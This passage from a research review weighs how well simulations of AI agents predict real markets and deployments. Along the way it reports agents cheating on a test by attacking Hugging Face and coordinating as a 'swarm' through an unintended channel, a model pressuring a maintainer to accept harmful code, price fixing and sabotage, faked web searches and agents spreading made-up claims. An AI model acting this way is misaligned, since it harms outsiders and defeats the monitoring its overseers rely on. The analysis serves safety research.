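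All the evidence about Haiku comes from runs in which no possessions changed hands, because the real market used only Opus. So the finding about unequal agents is a simulated result, though it draws on real people's wishes and possessions. The claim that people did not notice their disadvantage is also less certain than it sounds. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference, but 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

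Instructions seemed to matter less than in the pricing game, where Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by rewording a prompt. Goods sold for about $6 more when sellers told their agents to bargain hard, but almost entirely because those sellers had set higher asking prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay significantly less. However, participants chose their own instructions, and 69 people could easily be too few to detect a small effect.

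The four runs do not measure how agents' behavior changes when the stakes are real, since the bargaining took the same form in each. The real run was still useful for judging the results. For example, one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned, a purchase that would probably have been recorded as a success in a log of simulated deals.

### The AI Village

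The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives a larger group of agents more freedom. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day on shared goals such as raising money for charity. Each has its own virtual computer and a memory file, which the agent shortens when it gets too long. The agents talk in a group chat and can email outsiders.

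Shortening an agent's memory tends to remove the doubts and keep the conclusion, which other agents then build on. In one incident, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had made up. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction as gaslighting. In another, they offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, sent a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents recorded it as proof that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other people that Heifer's teams were using it to check eligibility for more than 100 million people.

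Kozobarich connects these episodes with controlled experiments. In one, agents adopted false claims as memories after other agents supported those claims with misleading evidence. In another, by political scientist Andy Hall, agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, and their constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The Village agents similarly turned an idea for a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with time capsules and environmental sensors within five minutes. So among agents with real tools, too, false memories have spread and pointless process has grown. The Village also showed how false claims can reach people outside the group.

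The comparison is less clear for sabotage. The agents that shared a server in Anthropic's simulation readily turned to sabotage. In one Village project, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage a shared game. Some gave themselves away in the chat, and others were very reluctant to try. The agents in the simulation believed that someone was obstructing them, which may explain the difference. Kozobarich's account is field observation without a control group, so it does not show how often any of these failures occurs.

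### Measuring the gap for a single agent

Tests of customer-service agents often use a language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with people. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it had to handle returns and order changes in a simulated shop. Its success rate on 115 tasks varied by almost nine percentage points, from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four models played the customer.

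The researchers then had people in four countries play the customer on 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With US participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, less than five points lower.

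Within individual difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and human results was much larger, averaging 15.1 points. With human customers, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of those it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of this pattern may come from sorting tasks on only five runs. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about one time in three, so some tasks in the lowest group were probably easier than they looked.

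The simulator's errors also differed between groups of customers. For speakers of Standard American English, the agent's average was 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated figure, but the typical gap at each level was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the average was 39.4% and the typical gap was 20.3 points. A firm that compared only the averages would have approved the simulator for Standard American English speakers without learning that it was wrong about individual tasks.

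The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 49% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24% of those with people. Human customers more often left something out or misunderstood the task. A developer working only from simulated conversations would therefore put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into helping it handle incomplete requests. The participants were following instructions about orders they had never placed, so real shoppers might behave differently again.

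In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and physical results trial by trial. They had an automated plan switch lights on and off in a smart-home simulator and then in a real home, where a camera watched the lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. In 42 of them, or 17.5%, the camera showed a light still on shortly after a command to turn it off. Once the lights had settled, they were in the correct state in all 240 trials.

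Whether the simulator was wrong depends on what the user needs. It was right every time for someone who wants the lights off overnight, but wrong in those 42 trials for an agent that checks the room a tenth of a second after giving the command and acts on what it sees. Similarly, a simulation of pricing agents might correctly predict the average price over a month but miss a brief spike that triggers a rival's software.

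A second simulator did not help. It agreed with the first on every trial that both could judge, and it also passed trials in which the camera had recorded a failure. This undermines the common practice of defending simulated tests by showing that simulators agree. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate workplaces in 65 specialised fields. It argues that the method is reliable because sufficiently capable simulators agree on 85.7% of comparisons between pairs of agents. This agreement shows that the ranking depends little on the choice of simulator. But simulators that omit the same feature of real workplaces will agree with each other and still be wrong.

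Physical measurements were more useful. Zhan and colleagues calculated failure rates for each kind of check from some of their physical trials, then predicted failures in a set-up they had not yet measured, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 sessions, their predictions were more accurate than those of a simpler baseline that ignored what was being checked. Under controlled lighting, though, a plain table of each device's measured delays was more accurate than their predictions in seven of eight sessions. The gap also varied between buildings. At two other sites, the reported state of the lights was never wrong, because the software waited for each device to confirm a change before reporting it.

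### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI built their simulation from past ChatGPT conversations. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, then did the same for real conversations after the model's release.

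When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the categories that OpenAI's older test of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The simulation's worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for the answer. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

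Assuming no change from the previous model would have been about as accurate overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, but in eight of the 11 where the rate really changed. An expensive simulation is therefore most worthwhile when there is reason to expect a change.

Even when GPT-5.4 answered conversations recorded after its own release, the simulated rates differed from the real ones because the test software did not reproduce the real surroundings exactly. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Starting from real conversations greatly reduced the suspicion problem. A detector based on GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but flagged only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

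This method would be harder to apply to a group of agents. Williams and colleagues hold the earlier conversation fixed and replace one reply. If a new pricing model charged less than the old one, its rivals would respond, but there would be no record of how. Researchers would have to simulate the rivals too, which would reintroduce the errors that real records avoid.

### Groups of people and the levels of a match

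Studies that use language models in place of people differ from tests of AI agents, but they have the best data on how a simulation can be right at one level and wrong at another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeats a large human experiment in which each participant repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. For each neighbour who cooperated, a participant earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. They earned nothing from neighbours who defected.

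Groups of agents running Meta's Llama 4 roughly followed the human trend, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. The researchers had chosen this model because, of the nine they tested, it came closest to the human data, so selection partly explains the match. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%. People varied much more, with a standard deviation of 17 points compared with 7. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, about 6% of people but only 0.3% of agents would cooperate in fewer than a tenth of rounds. A forecast based on the agents would then underestimate the number of such people by a factor of about 20.

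The agents also followed different rules from the humans. On the grid, agents who had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to humans who had just defected. The effect of planting a few people who always cooperate, in order to raise cooperation, would depend on this response. The simulation could therefore be wrong about whether cooperation would rise or fall, even though its overall trend was roughly correct.

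If a simulation matches the average outcome in a real system, that supports forecasting the same average under similar conditions. To forecast extreme cases, the simulation must also match the spread of outcomes, and to forecast the effect of a new rule, it must match how individuals react. This also applies when AI agents are studied as themselves rather than as stand-ins for people. If a simulated market reproduced the average price in a real one, a regulator still couldn't use it to predict the effect of banning hourly repricing without checking how each seller's software responds to its rivals.

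A simulation can predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 language models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions. One experiment measured how strongly people revise a sales forecast after an error. In an unstable market, the best weight to give the latest error was 0.94. People gave it 0.89 and GPT-4 gave it 0.33. Both underreacted, so GPT-4 counts as reproducing the human effect, but its shortfall was about 12 times as large as people's.

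### How little evidence concerns several agents

The models in that study reproduced human results less often when participants interacted. They succeeded in 37 of 55 attempts across the five experiments where each participant decided alone, and in 17 of 44 across the four where participants influenced one another. These totals are only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways and almost every model reproduced the human result in one particular interactive experiment.

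Zhang and colleagues did find, however, that one agent's error can spoil the information other agents rely on. In one experiment, some customers knew whether a product was good, and others had to infer this from the length of the queue. Some small models made poor choices even when they knew the product's value, so later customers could learn very little from the queue. This gives some reason to expect larger gaps for groups than for single agents.

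None of these studies measures that gap for AI agents. The studies by Seshadri, Zhan, Williams and their colleagues each tested one agent at a time. In the cooperation and business experiments, groups of language models interacted in the simulation, but the real side consisted of people. Project Deal had AI agents on both sides but did not test whether real stakes changed their behaviour, and the AI Village has no simulated counterpart.

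Andon Labs already has most of what a proper paired trial would need. It could have the same models, with the same instructions, run neighbouring vending machines in a simulation and on a real street, and count the price agreements in each. Someone would have to monitor the real machines and cancel any agreements, because price fixing is illegal.

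## Observation of deployed systems

Firms have let software set prices for years, so researchers can look for its effects in real markets, with real stakes, even without a paired trial. However, outsiders rarely know which program a firm runs or what the firm would have charged without it. Studies of pricing have partly worked around these problems, but most reports about groups of language-model agents have not.

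### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no public list of stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They tracked four measures of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week of the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures fell within four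 weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager facing a new competitor might buy software and cut margins at the same time, which would hide any increase the software caused. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption but should otherwise be unrelated to a station's margins. They used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software, because headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology.

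This works only if the brand did not otherwise change its pricing policy when it introduced the software. In a January 2021 draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also used local broadband quality as an instrument and got similar, somewhat larger estimates. That makes the assumption less of a concern, since a brand's national policy has little to do with local broadband.

Adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted than where none had, and they did not rise where only some had. In the 2021 draft, when both stations in a pair adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, and prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. When only one adopted, neither margins nor prices changed.

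The estimates changed between versions. The first draft, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), put the rise at 28% when both stations adopted. The 2021 draft used three pricing habits instead of four to identify adopters, and classed about 30% of stations as such. The finding that all local rivals must adopt for the rise to occur did not change, so it deserves more confidence than any of the percentages.

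In the 2021 draft, stations with no local competitor had no significant change in average margins, and their highest prices fell. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped these stations too, so the extra margin at other stations seems to come from weaker competition.

### How well the German results fit the simulations

Much of the German pattern fits the pricing simulations. Margins rose only in markets where competing stations had all adopted pricing software, and not until about a year after they had done so. Stations in those markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices.

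The stations' quick response is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were classed as adopters partly for reacting quickly to rivals. That classification doesn't explain why they became quicker to follow price cuts but not increases. However, as Dorner pointed out, ordinary competitors also match price cuts.

The cause of the delay is also unclear. The stations' managers may have needed the time to learn how to use the software, or the software may have needed it to learn about the market. A year of hourly prices is 8,760 periods, about 1% of a typical Q-learning run. Frick, who puts the German timescale at a couple of years, notes that this agrees with an earlier study of how people learn to collude.

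The programs that the stations used are unknown. According to Clark and Ershov, vendors say that their software trains on past data before it goes live, so it doesn't start with an empty table as the simulated programs did. Rival stations may also have bought the same product, since Harrington (2024) says that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. In that case, the shared design could have raised prices without two programs independently learning to collude. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software, which would help separate these explanations.

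Keppo and colleagues found that language models and Q-learners failed to coordinate in their simulations, and suggest this could explain why every rival has to adopt the software. The comparison is loose because prices at a German station without the software were presumably set by a person or a simpler rule, not an incompatible learning program.

Germany's fuel market also resembles the simulated duopoly more closely than most markets do. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time, so a pricing program has access to its rivals' prices, much as in the standard experiment. The results may not extend to industries where sellers keep their prices private. The effect may also have been limited to a few places at first. If 20% of stations adopted the software independently of their neighbours, both stations would have adopted it in only 4% of two-station markets.

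The German study is better evidence than any simulation about whether margins rise when all the petrol stations in an area use pricing software. It is much weaker evidence that the software learned to punish undercutting.

### Fast rules in online shops

Pricing software can raise prices even if it doesn't learn. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices. The retailer that changed prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those that changed prices weekly charged about 30% more.

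Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* illustrates how fast repricing can weaken competition. Suppose the competitive price is $15 and a fast retailer programs its software always to charge $3 less than a slower rival. If the slow retailer charges $15, the fast one immediately charges $12. The slow retailer can't win customers back by cutting its price further, so it may do better by charging $20 and letting the fast one charge $17. Shoppers then pay more than the competitive price at both shops, even though the fast retailer appears to be competing aggressively.

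The same thing happens in the standard duopoly. Suppose one firm keeps its price fixed for a long time, while its rival can respond at once with the most profitable price. The slow firm then does best by charging 1.64, and the fast firm's best reply is 1.54.

| How the firms set prices | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
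| At the same time, competing | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Slow firm first, fast firm replies | 1.64 | 1.54 | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.38 |
| Jointly, as a monopoly | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 1 |

Here a difference in speed is enough to produce a Δ of 0.38, without threats, agreement or learning. This is higher than the average Δ of Frick's learning programs.

In Brown and MacKay's calibrated model, average prices are 5% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. The figure does not come from observing how prices changed after a retailer bought faster software. The slower retailers may also be able to charge more for other reasons, such as having more loyal customers.

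In Brown and MacKay's model, prices can rise when only one firm has faster software. At German petrol stations, margins did not rise when only one station adopted pricing software, so a difference in speed is unlikely to explain the increase in margins there. But Brown and MacKay also show that prices can rise when all firms commit to automatic pricing rules, and they consider this a possible explanation of the German results, alongside collusion.

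Simple pricing rules can also go wrong without helping anyone. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon booksellers offering the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. A price starting at $100 would reach that level in about 52 rounds.

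The effect of a pricing rule can change direction as vendors improve it. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that online sellers who started using repricing tools cut their own prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by 9.7%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If a market went through both average changes, its price would end up almost where it began (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006).

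A forecast based on the first months of adoption would therefore have missed the later increase. The resulting price cycles look like the sawtooth pattern in Klein's simulations, but people designed this software to reset prices, while Klein's programs learned the pattern. Musolff found that cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. The accompanying model suggests that cycles could become much more common if the available tools stay the same, with prices averaging the monopoly level over a cycle.

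Researchers rarely derive a prediction from a simulation and then check it in a market, but Zhao and Berman (2025) did so in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, using simulated sellers that choose both prices and advertising bids. Such sellers can learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers their costs and can lead to lower prices where shoppers' search costs are high. As predicted, the link between algorithm use and prices in Amazon data became more negative as estimated search costs rose. Other differences between products could explain this correlation, but it is a reason not to assume, from experiments in which sellers choose only prices, that collusion between algorithms always hurts shoppers.

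### Shared software

In the most prominent enforcement case, the alleged mechanism was shared data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and US prosecutors accused it of using confidential information from competing landlords to push rents up. The company settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 and did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Rico, 2025).

The settlement terms indicate that the government was partly worried about an old-fashioned exchange of information between competitors, which has little to do with AI. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software must stop using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents, and may train on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases.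 According to a US Department of Justice filing, the company also may not gather sensitive data for its recommendations through phone calls or emails.

Private claims have led to larger payments. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for renters' claims, describes a fund of $359,925,000. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has since approved the settlement. Separately, the landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Defendants may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so these sums don't measure how much the software raised rents.

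Keppo and colleagues argue that their simulations support the theory behind the RealPage case, because prices were closer to competitive when only one of two sellers could see its rival's past prices. But the data in that experiment were ordinary prices, and the simulated sellers never had the kind of nonpublic information at issue in the case, such as active leases.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) tests more directly whether a shared software supplier weakens competition. It examines bids at five-minute intervals from large batteries that sell power to Australia's electricity grid. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider was known.

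Bids from batteries with the same software provider moved together, and did so more closely after a 2025 reform made public how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. Two copies of a program will react alike to the same news, so this alone is not evidence of collusion. Eschenbaum therefore looked for cases where a battery held back power that its owner could have sold at a profit, and asked whether selling it would have hurt other firms' batteries that used the same software.

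The test estimates a weight λ that the software seems to give to those other batteries' profits. A battery should offer more power only if

change in its owner's profit + λ × change in profit of other owners' batteries with the same provider > 0

Suppose selling more power would earn the owner $100 but, by lowering the market price, cost the other batteries $150. The battery would sell if λ = 0, which ignores the other batteries' losses, but would hold the power back if λ = 1, which counts those losses in full and brings the sum to −$50. Eschenbaum estimated a λ close to 1 during the evening peak. As a check, Eschenbaum replaced the other batteries in the calculation with similar ones from different providers, in 500 different combinations. None of these combinations explained the bidding as well as the original batteries did.

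The effect appeared only where one provider ran more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity bidding close to the market price. Below that share, there was no sign that the software took other owners' profits into account. Above about 70%, most of the capacity belonged to a single owner, which left too little data to test. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming everyone else's bids would have stayed the same.

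Eschenbaum infers λ from bids rather than from the software's code, and one electricity market may not resemble others. But the study gives forecasters something specific to measure, which is the supplier's share of the capacity that sets the price. An analysis based only on who owns the batteries would treat them as independent competitors.

In 2021, Dorner thought that it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms, but that pricing software shared by competitors might already need new legislation. The enforcement cases since then have mostly fitted that view. However, court records are a biased guide, because programs that independently learned to charge high prices might never appear in them, however common they were.

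We can't learn from these markets how language models set prices in practice. Keppo and colleagues explain that such deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, although Delta Air Lines has said that it uses generative AI for some domestic fares.

### Agents that coordinated unasked

The field evidence on language-model agents consists mainly of incidents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three that came to light between November 2025 and August 2026. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on risks from groups of agents.

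On 5 August 2026, OpenAI researchers told a security conference that a group of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were trying to get the answers. They coordinated through a channel that OpenAI had not intended them to use and began calling themselves a "swarm". One reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it".

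The UK's AI Security Institute reported that during testing, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. Copies of the model also coordinated with agents in other test runs.

In the third incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. People planned this coordination, so the incident is evidence about misuse of agents and the limits of monitoring them one at a time, rather than evidence that agents will coordinate on their own.

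The other two incidents show that unplanned coordination can harm outsiders, but both occurred during tests of hacking ability, not in everyday commercial use. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and was using models less inclined to refuse. A firm that deploys agents with ordinary safeguards can't assume it faces the same risk.

It also isn't clear how much being in a group changed the agents' behaviour. Anderson thinks the OpenAI agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Once in contact, they shared techniques and cited each other's behaviour as a reason to go on. Tests of single agents might therefore have revealed the inclination to cheat, but not how far a group would take it.

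OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to their peers. This explanation gives some reason to take simulations seriously. A tendency that comes from training stays with the model wherever it is used, so a simulation that uses the same model might reveal it.

Anthropic similarly traced the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. Anderson says the bad behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training from Opus 4.8. That claim seems too strong, since Andon Labs still caught Opus 4.8 fixing prices.

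### What a count of incidents leaves out

Forecasters can't calculate an incident rate because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Two incidents would imply a rate of one in 1,000 if they came from 2,000 runs and one in a million if they came from two million, and the incidents themselves would look the same in either case.

Developers must also notice an incident and then decide to publish it:

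reported incidents = runs × incident rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects eight and discloses four, while another has 100 incidents, detects 10 and discloses one. The second developer looks safer despite having ten times as many incidents. Likewise, a rise in reports may mean that monitoring has improved.

Detection can fail. OpenAI wiped its agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually created another. An attack on an outside company has a victim who may notice and report it, but when several shopping agents settle on a slightly worse deal for their users, nobody may know. Publicly reported incidents therefore probably overrepresent dramatic security breaches and underrepresent small, repeated losses.

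### Whether earlier work foresaw them

Anderson argues that researchers had anticipated all of this. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a group of agents might acquire harmful abilities or aims that no single member has. Another paper, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, had also warned of rogue swarms and of attackers who split harmful tasks between agents.

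These warnings were broadly right, and the one about split tasks closely matches the espionage case. The warning from Hammond and colleagues fits the OpenAI incident less well. The agents did gain abilities by sharing techniques, but if they were already trying to cheat, the goal can be attributed to individual agents after all.

A broad warning is also easy to count as a success. A report could list 20 dangers, each worded so loosely that something matching it has a 30% chance of happening in any given year. Even if the list reflected no special insight, about six dangers would seem to come true within a year, and the chance of at least one match would be 99.9%. Judging such a list requires counting the warnings that did not come true and asking how likely each match was anyway. The passage Anderson quotes gives no date, probability or test for deciding whether it was right. Dorner's judgement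 about shared pricing software is easier to score because Dorner said which problem was likely to matter first.

Simulations can also give false reassurance. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which examined how bad ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce with current methods. Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, because researchers have to guess which ideas would catch on in a real group. The OpenAI incident is consistent with Anderson's suggestion, but it doesn't refute the study, since OpenAI had turned its monitoring off.

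Few developers had run tests that might have predicted these incidents. According to Anderson, Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in AI developers' system cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card. An agent's behavior in a vending machine competition is weak evidence of whether it will join other agents in cheating on an exam.

Anthropic modelled at least one experiment, the one with incompatible tasks, on conflicts it had already seen in real use, so the resemblance can't count as a successful prediction. The experiment can still help to explain the behaviour, since Anthropic can change the model or the instructions and see whether the sabotage stops. To learn how well the experiment predicts, Anthropic would have to record the sabotage rate it expects from a new model in real use before releasing it, then compare that with the rate it observes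 after release.

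## Turning a simulation result into a forecast

Suppose a regulator reads that language models keep prices high in a simulated market, and wants to know how much UK shoppers might overpay as a result. The six steps below work through that question for products that four retailers sell online. Figures are illustrative unless a named study supplies them.

### Step 1: Write a forecast that someone can check

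In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that predictions built on words like "significantly" are hard to falsify and so do little to improve the model behind them. The forecast "AI agents pose a significant risk of collusion" has this problem. If a risk model instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, its developers know they have to review it.

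To be checkable, a forecast needs a population, an outcome and a date. The regulator might start with the 10,000 best-selling household products that exactly four UK retailers sold online in December 2026. It could then forecast that, by the end of 2028, 150 of them will have spent at least six months priced 5% or more above comparable products whose prices people set.

The regulator needs that comparison because nobody can observe what the same products would have cost without AI agents. It should decide in advance how to choose comparable products, or it could later pick the ones that make the forecast look right.

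### Step 2: Break it into links

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the frequency of some triggering event, times the probability that the whole harmful sequence follows, times the harm. They have mostly applied this to cyberattacks, and they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Overcharging for a defined list of products is more concrete than that, but there is no attacker whose attempts one could count, so shares of products take the place of frequencies:

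expected overcharge = N × a × r × e × d × s × V

| Link | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| N: products in the population | 10,000 |
| a: share for which at least one seller lets an agent set the price | 30% |
| r: share of those for which all four sellers do | 20% |
| e: share of those for which prices rise | 25% |
| d: time before an entrant, an upgrade or a regulator ends the rise | 0.75 years |
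| s: size of the rise | 10% |
| V: yearly sales per product | £200,000 |

All four sellers use agents for 600 products, and prices rise for 150 of them. Shoppers overpay by £200,000 × 0.75 × 0.10 = £15,000 on each of those 150, or £2.25 million in total.

Forecasters can easily misjudge rivals' adoption by a wide margin. Suppose each retailer uses an agent for one product in five. If the retailers decide independently, all four will use agents for only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of products, or 16 of the 10,000. If a shopping platform switches on the same agent for all its sellers, the figure could be as high as 2,000. The number of sellers that must adopt before prices change is also uncertain. Margins at German petrol stations rose only where every local rival had adopted pricing software, but online repricing tools have changed prices when a single seller adopted them. A fuller forecast would add a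 separate calculation for products where only one, two or three retailers use agents.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each link. They use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every link, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes fitting Beta distributions to the experts' probabilities, which keeps every draw between 0 and 1. It also suggests using the results to find bottleneck steps, where a safeguard would do the most good.

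The regulator can make a rough estimate of the uncertainty by hand. Suppose each of the five links from a to s could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, giving a range of £0.5 million to £10.6 million. If the errors are all in the same direction, the factor is 2⁵ = 32 and the range is £70,000 to £72 million. The errors could easily be correlated, since an unusually good pricing agent might spread faster, raise prices more often and keep them up for longer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists such dependence and scarce data among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risks.

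Simulated markets help estimate e and, less directly, d and s, but they won't narrow the estimates of a or r, however many runs we do. A regulator with a small budget may therefore learn more by asking retailers what software they use than by building a better simulation.

### Step 3: Update by how surprising the result is

To estimate e, the regulator first needs the probability that the simulated effect occurs in real markets at all. Suppose it starts at 10%, and then a study reports high prices in a simulated market. How far the estimate should rise depends on how likely that report was in either case:

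new probability = (prior × P(result if real)) / (prior × P(result if real) + (1 − prior) × P(result if not real))

Suppose researchers would get the result 95% of the time if the risk is real and 60% of the time if it is not. The second number is high because programs in simulated markets also keep prices up for reasons that may not apply to real shops, such as too little experimentation. In 1,000 similar situations, the risk would be real in 100, and researchers would get the result in 95 of those. They would also get it in 540 of the other 900. The new probability that the risk is real is 95/(95 + 540), or about 15%.

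Suppose the agents also pass a hard transfer test, in which they keep prices high against unfamiliar rivals running other vendors' software. If agents pass 60% of the time when the risk is real and 15% of the time when it is not, passing raises the estimated probability that the risk is real from 15% to 41%, while failing would have lowered it to 8%. The transfer test is much more informative than the original study because its outcome depends more on whether the risk is real.

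Each new result should count in full only if it could have come out differently from the earlier ones. Five studies like the first would raise the estimate from 10% to 53% if they were independent. But many pricing studies use the same demand formula, and several share most of a prompt. If all five have the same flaw, the estimate should be much closer to 15%, where it stood after one study, than to 53%.

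Selective publication weakens a result in a similar way. Suppose a single design produces high prices 60% of the time if the risk is real and 20% if it is not. One such result, from a team that tried only one design, raises a 10% prior to 25%. If the team tried five designs and published one that produced high prices, it would have a result to publish 99% of the time if the risk is real and 67% if it is not, assuming the designs succeed or fail independently. The same published result then raises the 10% prior only to 14%.

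Simulations with language models involve so many free choices that researchers can also try many designs without intending to select among them. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every prompt told the agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but the researchers varied whether this appeared as prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the layout alone shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused the largest shift in GPT-5.2 shifted the rate by one point in another leading model.

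In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) found a similar spread when language models stood in for survey respondents. Cummins re-ran part of a published study with 66 defensible combinations of settings. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have reported a poor match or a very good one. In a separate test of 252 combinations, settings that did well by one measure often did badly by another, so it is hard to recommend one set-up.

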